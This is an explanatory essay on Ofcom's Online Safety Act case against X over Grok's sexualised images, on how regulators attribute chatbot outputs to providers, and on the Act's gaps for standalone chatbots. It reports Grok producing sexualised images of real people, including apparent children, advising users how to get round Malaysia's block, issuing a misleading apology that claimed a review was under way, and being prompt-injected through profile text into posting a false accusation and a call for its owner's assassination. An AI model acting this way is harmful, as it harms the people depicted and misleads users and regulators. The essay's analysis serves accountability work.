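# Regulatory enforcement against AI providers whose products publicly defy the regulator

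## Ofcom, the Online Safety Act and the Grok dispute

An AI chatbot can produce public messages mocking its regulator many times a day while the company that makes it says nothing. The regulator then has to work out whether anyone has broken a rule and what it can do about a company that does not seem to care.

Something close to this happened in January 2026 with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Over the new year, users of the social network X had been getting Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, some of them apparently children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, Grok told a user in Malaysia that the block was easy to get round, and journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automated insult. In the UK, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and was still investigating in mid-October, according to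 Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The British case is worth following closely because the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets out both what an online service must do and what Ofcom may do when the service falls short.

### What the Act requires

Ofcom mainly regulates broadcasters, phone and broadband companies and the post, and manages the radio spectrum. The Online Safety Act also gave it the job of making online services safer for people in the UK. Ofcom enforces the Act, but only Parliament can widen its scope, and this limit has mattered a good deal for chatbots.

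Ofcom (2026) explained in a statement on 3 February that the Act broadly covers services on which users share content with each other ("user-to-user" services), search services, and services that publish pornography. These are regulated services, and the company legally responsible for one, its provider, has duties under the Act. X is a user-to-user service, so its provider has many such duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the public record of the case, sets them out.

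The provider must first carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of how people might encounter illegal content on the service or use it to commit certain crimes. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess the risks to them. It must update its assessments before making any significant change to the service. Adding an image generator to a social network looks like such a change, and Ofcom set out to determine, among other things, whether X updated its assessments when it should have.

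The provider must then act on what it found. The Act classes some illegal content as "priority" content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The provider must take proportionate measures to stop people encountering this material, limit how long it stays up, and remove it swiftly after learning of it. The provider has a further duty to keep pornography away from children, which includes using "highly effective" age checks. Users must also have an easy way to report content and complain.

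The Act's duties were fairly new when the Grok story broke. Those on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025 and those on protecting children on 25 July 2025. By the time it opened the X case, Ofcom had launched investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, one of them for £1 million (Ofcom, 2026). It had not yet enforced the Act against a company with anything like X's resources and public reach.

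A provider breaches the Act when it fails to carry out one of its duties. An illegal picture posted by a user does not by itself put X in breach. Ofcom judges whether the provider took appropriate steps to protect people, and leaves decisions about particular posts to the platform ("Ofcom is not a censor", as its announcement put it). So a provider could in principle host some illegal material and still comply, if its systems were reasonable and it took the material down quickly. It could also be in breach before anyone had posted anything illegal, if it had never done the risk assessment. Most of the relevant evidence is about the company's internal systems and decisions, which is why Ofcom can also demand information. These demands, called information notices, are legally binding, and Ofcom can punish a provider separately for ignoring one.

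Before Ofcom can make a finding it must send the provider a provisional notice of contravention, with its evidence, and consider the reply. Its final finding is a confirmation decision. The main sanctions are:

- an order to take particular steps, either to comply or to repair harm;
- a fine;
- a court order requiring payment companies or advertisers to stop serving the provider;
- a court order requiring internet companies to block access to the service in the UK.

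The two kinds of court order are called business disruption measures. Ofcom has to ask a court to impose them.

### Grok and the companies behind it

xAI released Grok in November 2023. People meet it in two main places, and the difference matters legally. On X, Grok has an account like any other. A user tags the account in a post, or in a reply to someone else's post, as Davies, in *UK watchdog investigates Elon Musk's X over sexualised AI Grok images*, describes, and Grok answers in the same thread, where other people can read it. Grok also exists as a separate app and website, where a user talks to it alone. In the summer of 2025 xAI added an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" for adult content.

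A picture that Grok posts on X is content on a user-to-user service. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' note *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act treats AI-generated material as user content once users share it on such a service. A picture from a private session in the app is a harder case, and Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok over the creation of illegal images.

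Some of Grok's rudeness is a product feature. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a stock-market filing in which Grok's parent company tells investors that certain modes exist to produce more candid or irreverent output. The company names the "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode. Because neither is a text mode, the filing is only weak evidence about the text Grok posts on X, but it does make it harder to treat the chatbot's insolence as purely accidental.

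The corporate structure has changed several times, so news reports from different months use different names for the same company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, states that xAI acquired X's parent company on 28 March 2025 and that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI therefore owned X at the time of the scandal, and the second acquisition came three weeks into Ofcom's investigation. SpaceX now reports Grok and X together as parts of one AI business. It also warns investors in the filing that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval.

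Ofcom used the name xAI in all its documents from early 2026, before the company was renamed. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, with "SI" for "super intelligence". *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) attributes the change to President Trump's call for a shift to that term. *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) adds that Trump had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

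X Internet Unlimited Company provides X, and Ofcom's case record still named it in October, after both takeovers and both changes of name. xAI provides the standalone Grok. One man controls both companies and both services offer the same chatbot, but the duties apply to each provider separately, and a case against one does not cover the other.

### The images

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of other people, often ones those people had posted themselves. A typical request was "Put her in a bikini", while others asked for transparent clothing or a sexual pose. Grok posted the altered picture as a public reply, so the person in the photograph and other readers could find it underneath that person's own post. Most of the targets were women and girls.

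Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. About 6% of the generated images depicted public figures. They showed more than 350 different people, about a third of them political figures.

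These numbers are good evidence of what people were using Grok for on X that week, but they are not a count of illegal images. A picture of someone in a bikini may or may not meet the legal definition of an intimate image, and the label "minimal attire" does not show whether the person consented. The ages were estimated by Google's Gemini model, in a band that includes adults of 18. Still, 2% of a sample this size probably means hundreds of pictures of apparent children or people close to it, from a single week and excluding the app. Ofcom said only that the images "may amount to" intimate image abuse or child sexual abuse material. Sharing such images was already a crime in the UK, but creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, became a crime only on 6 February, after the worst of the episode.

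X first responded in the second week of January by limiting Grok's image generation and editing to paying users, though the standalone app still offered them free. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported critics' view that this did not fix much. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would stop generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that is illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. That seems to have been sensible, since *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok had still been producing sexualised pictures on request, even when the user said the subject had not consented.

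Musk treated the dispute as an attack on speech. He wrote on X that the UK wanted "any excuse for censorship", that the critics "just want to suppress free speech", and that the British government was "fascist". The charge of censorship is weak in one respect, because Ofcom does not order the removal of particular posts and the Act does not require X to hide anything from people outside the UK. It is stronger against the heaviest sanction, blocking a site, which Ofcom itself accepts could affect freedom of expression.

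xAI's own contribution was shorter. When the Associated Press emailed it for comment, the media address sent back an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". The agency had already had the same three words from a different address when it asked about the wider backlash.

### Ridicule, stonewalling and breach of duty

The reply "Legacy Media Lies" went to journalists, whom a company has no legal duty to answer, so it does not show a refusal to deal with the authorities. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January, and both X and xAI answered in time, though Simmons & Simmons describe Ofcom as unsatisfied with X's answer. The same difference between dealings with the regulator and with the press appeared in May. X gave Ofcom public commitments on terrorist and hate content, with targets for how fast it would review reports, but its UK spokesperson did not respond to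 a request for comment, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026).

The group took a different tone again with investors. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus listed the inquiries into Grok's images as a business risk that could bring lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The prospectus suggests that regulators can influence the company, although a regulator would probably conclude the opposite from its press statements alone.

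It helps to distinguish three kinds of conduct. Ridicule is public mockery of a regulator or its decisions, by a company or through its product. Grok's remark about the Malaysian block is an example, though the automated reply, strictly speaking, insults the press rather than a regulator. Stonewalling is failing to answer a regulator's request for information or action, or giving an empty answer. A breach of duty is failing to do what the Act requires of the service.

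One of Ofcom's smaller cases involved both a breach of duty and stonewalling. On 4 September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, which breached its duties to children, and another £30,000 for failing to respond to a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The penalties were separate, so the provider would have owed the £30,000 even if its age checks had been perfect.

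Ofcom did not impose a third fine for disrespect, and could not have done so under the Act, because it can only punish a failure to do something the law requires. The law requires a provider to answer information notices accurately, completely and on time, and to assess risks, deal with illegal content and protect children. It does not require a provider, or its chatbot, to speak respectfully of Ofcom, so an insult alone is not grounds for a provisional notice. A mocking post could still lead to enforcement for another reason, for instance if it included an illegal image, but Ofcom's case would then rest on how the provider handled illegal images, not on the mockery.

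## Working out whose defiance it is

Before a regulator treats a mocking post as defiance, it needs to know who was behind it. A chatbot writes more or less what people ask it to write, so a user can easily get one to insult Ofcom, and the provider may have done nothing except run the service. But the provider also decides the chatbot's personality, and its staff can post through the chatbot's account, so Ofcom cannot assume that the company was uninvolved. Attribution means deciding whether an output counts as the provider's own act or statement, and much of that work is ordinary investigation.

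### Tracing an output to its source

An investigator should start by recovering the prompt. On X this is often easy because the prompt is public, but people share these posts as screenshots, which may show only the answer. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* complains that most of the outlets reporting an "apology" from Grok in January 2026 never mentioned that a user had asked for one. Saving the whole thread and the user's profile also helps, since either can affect the answer. A conversation in the standalone app has no public thread, so Ofcom would need the log from the user or the company.

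The next step is to repeat the request without the loaded wording. If the user asked for "a defiant non-apology", a neutral version might be "What happened with the image of 28 December?" Defiance that appears only on request is weak evidence about the provider. If the chatbot gives a defiant answer to a neutral question, the tone probably comes from its training or its instructions, and the provider is responsible for both. Answers vary between runs, so the investigator should ask many times, in a fresh thread, from a new account with an empty profile, and if possible on the same version of the model.

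This test would have been useful in November 2025, when Grok was praising Musk extravagantly. PC Gamer reported Musk's claim that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated it. Some of the questions probably were bait, such as one that led Grok to say Musk would have built a more resilient Soviet state faster. But The Daily Dot's *Second-hand embarrassment* describes a user who simply asked Grok to choose between Musk and two quarterbacks, Peyton Manning and Ryan Leaf, in an American football draft. Grok picked Musk "without hesitation". Musk's explanation doesn't cover that answer, because the question didn't invite flattery.

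The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's messages. It often includes persona instructions, which set the chatbot's tone and character. These are good evidence of what the provider wanted, because someone at the company put them there. If Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ridicule officials, the ridicule would be largely the company's, no matter who had asked the question.

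xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, but Ofcom should not rely on the published copy alone, because the live one has changed in ways the company says it did not intend. In February 2025, X users noticed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it and said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). So Ofcom would want the exact prompt in force when the post went out, with a history of who changed it and when. It can demand both in an information notice.

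A system prompt that doesn't tell the model to be rude does not fully clear the provider of responsibility. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand" their system prompts, and that their initial training uses unfiltered online data. The rudeness could come from that training.

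The investigator should also check whether a person wrote the post. Signs include that it replies to nobody, is written in the team's name, and contains technical details the model could not have known. The word "we" is not a reliable sign, because Grok's generated replies use it too, as Futurism noticed in January. The account's access records should settle whether a person wrote it.

Finally, Ofcom can tell the provider about the post and see how it responds. If the company promptly removes or corrects the post, it is hard to describe as company policy. If the company leaves it up, the case for attributing it to the company gets stronger, though perhaps only a little, because Grok's account posts constantly and no company could disown every silly reply. The company's silence would be weak evidence unless Ofcom had identified the particular post in writing, on a known date.

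### The defiant posts

Grok's two best-known posts from January 2026 were both responses to requests. One user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and the note expressed deep regret over a sexualised image of two young girls that Grok had posted on 28 December. Techdirt recounts that, in the replies underneath, Grok was asked for "a defiant non-apology", and its answer included "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal" and "Deal with it." Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks.

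Neither post is evidence of what xAI thought, because the prompts completely explain both. If Ofcom took "Deal with it" as the company's contempt, it would also have to take the earlier note as the company's remorse, and the company had expressed neither.

The apology was probably the more misleading of the two. It included a claim that xAI "is reviewing to prevent future issues", and journalists took it seriously. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists headlines from Reuters, CNBC and Newsweek that presented Grok's text as an explanation or an apology. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that a search of the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk had found no official acknowledgement. A regulator relying on the headlines might have waited for a fix that nobody at the company had promised.

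The company's actual position emerged on 3 and 4 January. Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X issued a similar warning, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). This position put the responsibility on users and was neither an apology nor a refusal to obey anyone.

The reply about Malaysia is harder to classify. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) quotes it as beginning "Yep, still here!" and then calling the country's block "pretty lightweight — easy to bypass with a VPN or DNS tweak". (A VPN makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and DNS turns website names into addresses.) eWeek does not quote the user's question, but the reply's wording suggests the user asked whether Grok was still available. If so, the user chose the subject but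 did not ask for the cheerful tone or the advice. Those would have come from the model's usual manner, which would make the provider more responsible for this reply than for "Deal with it". The reply still does not show that anyone at xAI decided to defy Malaysia. Repeatedly asking Grok a plain question about availability would show whether it gave the advice routinely or only once.

In August 2026, users found that Grok would repeat text from their X profiles. They used this to make it post a false accusation that its owner, Elon Musk, viewed child sexual abuse material, along with a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes the episode. Grok then generated text attributing the accusation to prompt injection, which means planting text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction.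 That explanation fits what users had done, but because it came from Grok, an investigator should get the cause from xAI's engineers or logs.

xAI clearly did not want its product to call for Musk's death, so the August posts help in interpreting the others. If users can get Grok to attack the man who controls it, they can certainly get it to attack Ofcom. The posts also exposed a fault in the product, which the company was responsible for fixing whatever it thought of the insults.

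### An apology that did come from the company

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Late that Friday a long apology appeared on Grok's account. xAI's staff had written this one, and it reads quite differently from the January note. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. The staff said a faulty update had gone live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. They blamed old instructions that the update had brought back by mistake, and had run experiments to find which lines caused the trouble. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

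Ofcom could treat a statement like this as the company's own account of what went wrong, and hold the company to it. The statement also shows why a regulator should not accept the first explanation it hears. On 9 July Musk said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Two days later his staff traced the compliance to instructions the company had written. Musk's explanation is compatible with theirs, but it doesn't identify anything the company did.

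xAI made attribution harder by using Grok's account for the statement. Within days the same account was posting generated replies such as "we fixed a bug", which a casual reader could easily mistake for more news from the staff. If a provider wants to argue that its chatbot does not speak for it, it would do well to put out official statements somewhere else.

### What courts have decided

The most frequently cited case is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible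 for everything on its website (Sookman, 2024).

The result seems right but narrow. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently neither side gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. The claim also depended on Moffatt having reasonably relied on false information, and people don't rely on insults in that way.

A German order against xAI is much closer to the present problem, because it concerns text that Grok's account posted on X in reply to a user. On 6 August 2025 Grok posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denied receiving government money. LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), an interim injunction from the Hamburg Regional Court, forbade xAI to make or spread the claim about Campact. Each breach could cost xAI up to €250,000.

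The court addressed attribution in only a few lines, holding that the AI origin of the post made no difference. Readers would still take it as a statement of fact, especially since Grok described its answers as based on facts. The court held that the company running the account was responsible for what appeared there and had made the statement its own by presenting it on the account.

The case gives this broad principle only limited support. xAI had a chance to respond but made no submission, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* also records. Since xAI had the burden of showing that the claim was true, the court treated it as false for the purposes of the proceedings. The court held no oral hearing, and its order is provisional. Still, later German decisions are consistent with the principle. The law firm CMS's *Germany* case note reports that in May 2026 a court held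 a chatbot's misleading answers to be an unfair commercial practice by Aesthetify, the company operating it. DAC Beachcroft reports that a Munich court sided with publishers who argued that an AI summary in search results was the search company's own statement.

On the Hamburg court's reasoning, xAI might also have to answer for "Deal with it", but a court would still have to decide whether the words were unlawful. "Deal with it" is merely rude, whereas the Hamburg court considered the sentence about Campact a damaging falsehood.

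English law is less settled. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Enyo Law's summary notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce thought a company could be liable for an AI's statement if the company adopted or authorised it, or held it out as its own. The taskforce's views are not law, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other technologies.

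By that test, the July 2025 apology is clearly xAI's statement and "Deal with it" probably is not. The law firm Shoosmiths advises organisations to tell users that a chatbot's views are not the organisation's. Such a disclaimer could well defeat the argument that an insult was official, but it would not excuse a failure to deal with illegal images.

### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the English High Court on 3 June 2026 after users had made sexualised images of her with Grok, including a video of an assault. Her claim is for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, describes the central question as who made the image, the user or the company that built the tool.

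The company's defence is dated 29 October and became public in November. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company argues that reasonable viewers would see the images still online as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Its answer on data protection is partly that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video.

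Asato replied that the company wanted "to have it both ways". She said it had admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controlled. If she described the defence accurately, the argument about prompts is considerably weaker. Such rewriting would also affect the investigator's first step, since the prompt visible on X might differ from the one the model received, and Ofcom would need both.

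Asato's case concerns private information and personal data, and Burges Salmon notes that the taskforce's statement does not cover data protection. A win for her would therefore not make xAI the speaker of everything Grok posts. But the court may have to decide how responsible a company remains for an output when a user supplied the idea, and Ofcom would find the answer useful.

### Should providers answer for these outputs?

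The first reason to hold the provider responsible is that it trains the model, writes its instructions and runs the account, and can change all of them. The user who typed a prompt can do none of this and may be impossible to find. A chatbot is not a legal person, so if the provider can always blame the user, victims and regulators will often have nobody to pursue. The provider also benefits from a reputation for irreverence, so it seems fair that it should bear some of the consequences.

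The case against attributing a chatbot's defiance to its provider is that the user may have supplied nearly all the content. If one person asks for an apology and another asks for defiance, it makes little sense to say the company issued both. Attribution would also be easy to abuse, because anyone who wanted xAI in trouble could get Grok to insult Ofcom and send in the screenshot. Providers would probably respond by making their chatbots refuse to joke about officials, which would be a loss to users who had done nothing wrong. Developers also cannot foresee every request, and the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

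It seems best to separate responsibility for running a system from authorship of what it says. A provider can be responsible for running a system that posts illegal images, or that anyone can hijack through a profile, without being the author of every sentence the system produces. Ofcom's powers concern responsibility for running the system. The argument about foreseeability also weakens with time, because after a fault has been in the news for a week, the provider can hardly call the next example unforeseeable.

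xAI has continued to emphasise the user's part. In July 2026 it sued a man in the US, alleging that he had misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material. It may be right about him, and people who make such material should face the consequences. But a user's guilt does not settle whether the provider took reasonable precautions, and both can be at fault for the same image.

### Mockery as protected expression

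An insult breaches no duty under the Act, even if Ofcom traces it to the company. Human rights law also protects it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to express and receive opinions, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires public bodies such as Ofcom to respect that freedom. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that the protection extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Both companies and individuals have this right.

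Criticism of public authorities gets particularly strong protection. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993) the House of Lords held that a council could not sue for libel, because the threat of being sued would discourage people from criticising government. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a regulator.

The Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime in the UK to send "grossly offensive" messages over a public network, but ordinary ridicule falls well short of that. In 2012 the High Court quashed Paul Chambers's conviction under the same section of the Act for joking on Twitter about blowing up an airport. The judges said the law left people free to make satirical and rude comments, including distasteful ones. The newer communications offences in the Online Safety Act cover things like threats and knowingly false messages intended to cause harm, but not making fun of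 Ofcom.

A chatbot has no right to free expression, but the user who asked for the joke does, and so do the company that published it and the people who want to read it. "Deal with it" is therefore protected no matter whom it is attributed to.

Other countries take a different view. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Ankara investigated Grok over replies containing insults and swearing. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the offensive words could themselves be the basis for a case there. If Ofcom appeared to be acting on a similar basis, the company would have a ground for challenging an otherwise sound decision, and Musk's complaints about censorship would be much more convincing.

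### When an output becomes evidence

Article 10 does not stop Ofcom from using a post to prove something else. Although the mockery itself is irrelevant, a mocking post may contain relevant information about how the service works.

Advice on evading a block is one example. Explaining what a VPN does is generally lawful, and newspapers often do it. The advice matters more if the provider has promised to keep a feature from users in some country while its chatbot routinely tells those users how to get it. A single reply would not show this, so Ofcom would want to see the chatbot give the same advice in answer to neutral questions, and keep giving it after Ofcom had told the provider about the problem.

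False statements about compliance also matter. The January apology referred to a review at xAI, and readers could reasonably have concluded that the problem was being dealt with. Days later, according to a *Wired* count quoted by Techdirt, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. This does not prove that there was no review, but it gives Ofcom a reason to ask the company whether there was one, who carried it out and what changed. If the company gave a false answer to an information notice, it would be responsible for that falsehood and Ofcom could act on it.

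The most useful evidence shows that the provider knew about a fault and left it in place. Grok's sexualised images after X's January curbs may be an example. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok and found that the problem had eased on its public account but not in the chatbot itself. They wrote their prompts to test the limits, so the results are weak evidence of what Grok does unprompted. The results are still relevant here because the company had said it was fixing how Grok handled exactly this kind of request. It also matters where each test was run, because Ofcom has limited reach over the standalone Grok.

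To show that a provider knew of a fault, Ofcom needs to establish when someone reported it, who at the company saw the report, what they changed, and whether the fault remained afterwards. Internal warnings would be especially valuable. New Mexico alleges in a lawsuit against Musk and his companies that they ignored warnings from staff about Grok, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). That is only an allegation so far, but documents proving it would be far more useful to a regulator than rude posts.

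| Output | Who determined the content | Relevance to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Deal with it" post, January 2026 | A user, who asked for defiance | None by itself; protected expression |
| "Heartfelt" apology, January 2026 | A user, who asked for an apology | Not an admission by xAI; a reason to ask whether the review it mentions took place |
| "Still here!" reply about Malaysia, January 2026 | Probably the model's usual manner, in answer to a user's question | The tone is irrelevant; the advice matters if it is routine and continues after notice |
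| Attacks on Musk, August 2026 | Users, through text in their profiles | No evidence of the company's views; evidence of a fault, especially if it persists |
| Apology for antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI's staff | The company's own statement, including its account of the cause |
| "Legacy Media Lies" emails, January and February 2026 | xAI, which sent the fixed reply | The company's own ridicule, but lawful |
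| Claim about Campact, August 2025 | The model, in reply to a user | Attributed to xAI by the Hamburg court in an interim order |
| Sexualised images made after the January curbs | Users' requests together with Grok's design | Possible evidence that the provider left a known fault in place |

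## Checking that the law covers the chatbot

Once Ofcom knows who is responsible for an output, it has to check that the Online Safety Act gives it power over that product and that company. That depends on how the chatbot works, not on how much harm it does. If two chatbots run on the same model and produce the same illegal picture, Ofcom may be able to act against only one of them.

The authorities took a while to agree on what the law covered. According to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, the chair of a Commons committee complained in November 2025 of "conflicting evidence" from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Act covered generative AI. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area.

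### The Act's tests

A service is user-to-user if it has a function that lets one user come across content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared, even if nobody uses that function. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The pornography category covers services that publish pornography themselves rather than host what users post. Part 3 of the Act sets out the main duties of user-to-user and search services, and Part 5 sets out those of pornography publishers.

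In its statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom turned these definitions into a test for chatbots. A chatbot is outside the Act altogether only if it meets all of these conditions:

- people can use it to interact with the chatbot but not with each other;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even if a chatbot passes this test, the Act may not cover much of what it produces. Ofcom explained that pictures and videos a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act. The exceptions are pornography, which the provider must keep behind age checks, and material that users can share with other users of the chatbot. So Ofcom has to ask whether the Act covers the service, and then whether it covers the particular content that caused the trouble.

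The service must also have links with the UK. A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users (the Act gives no figure) or if the UK is one of its target markets. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a user-to-user or search service also qualifies if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The provider doesn't need an office, staff or servers in the UK, which is one reason foreign providers object to the Act. X clearly has links with the UK on any of these grounds.

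### Four designs

Grok's account on X is the easiest case, because it is a chatbot inside a social network. Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that shared AI output counts as user content, as Jersey Evening Post's *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools* reported, so X had more than a year's notice of that interpretation. X would probably fail if it argued that Grok, rather than its users, made the pictures. The Act's definition includes content a user produces by applying an automated tool, and tagging Grok with a request to alter a photograph seems to fit that description.

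But if someone makes the same request in a private session with a standalone chatbot that draws only on its own model and has no sharing function, any illegal picture it makes is neither user-generated content nor a search result. This is why Ofcom's investigation covered X and not xAI. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, said that making sense of this decision takes more than "a superficial understanding" of the Act.

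In its decision on xAI's Grok, Ofcom ruled out only a case about the creation of illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, which it could not have done if the whole service were outside the Act. It also continued to demand answers from xAI about the risks of the standalone product. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) describes the decision more broadly than Ofcom did, saying that Grok has no user-to-user or search element and so falls outside the Act.

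A chatbot that searches more than one website is a search service, so its provider has duties about illegal material that people encounter in or through the results. Those duties do not cover images the chatbot generates without searching, so adding web search to an image generator does not bring those images into scope. Many chatbots search for only some answers, and Ofcom would need to know whether the chatbot had searched for the answer in question. Companies have used the uncertainty to argue both sides. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, one speaker complained that some argue generative AI is a search service "while others argue the opposite".

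Ofcom can also use the rules on pornography against AI products, and it has already done so. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* concerned a "nudification" site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs. Ofcom treated the company as a pornography publisher under Part 5 and fined it £50,000 for having no proper age checks and another £5,000 for not complying with an information request.

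Novi Ltd runs Joi.com, a companion chatbot service where people talk to AI characters. When Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Novi on 15 January 2026, it put the service's audience at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. The number of UK users was large, even though they made up less than 5% of the total.

Ofcom's case against Novi has a different legal basis from its case against Itai Tech. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36 of the Act, both in Part 3. Section 12 requires user-to-user services to keep pornography away from children, and section 36 requires a written assessment of whether children are likely to use the service. Ofcom therefore seems to regard Joi.com as a place where users can encounter each other's content, and not simply as a publisher. Ofcom would have to show this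 if Novi disputed it. The case was still open in June.

Which Part applies affects what Ofcom can demand. Part 5 requires a publisher to keep children out, but not to stop an adult who has passed the age check from making an illegal picture of a colleague. A user-to-user service also has duties about illegal content, but only for material that other users may encounter. The age-check duties exclude text-only pornography, so a companion bot that writes explicit messages but makes no pictures may avoid them.

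### The power to close the gap

Parliament has given ministers a way to deal with standalone chatbots, but they have not used it yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its section 248 added section 216A to the Online Safety Act with immediate effect. Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, a form of secondary legislation that ministers make under an existing Act without needing a new one.

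The regulations must aim to reduce the risks to people in the UK from "illegal AI-generated content" or from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences". Priority offences are the crimes that make illegal content "priority" content. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can. This definition would cover many ordinary products with an AI feature, so ministers may exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds.

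For the services that remain, the regulations can impose duties like those on user-to-user and search services, and give Ofcom matching powers to demand information and impose fines. If the regulations cover services based abroad, they must apply the existing tests of links with the UK. Section 216A covers only illegal content, so it would not let ministers ban a chatbot from mocking Ofcom.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation will close on 26 January 2027 and regulations will go to Parliament that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) adds that ministers are asking only how to close the gap, and that they propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. Both Houses must approve the regulations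 before they take effect. Until then, Ofcom has no more power over a standalone chatbot's illegal images than it had in February. The new duties are very unlikely to apply to pictures made before the regulations take effect.

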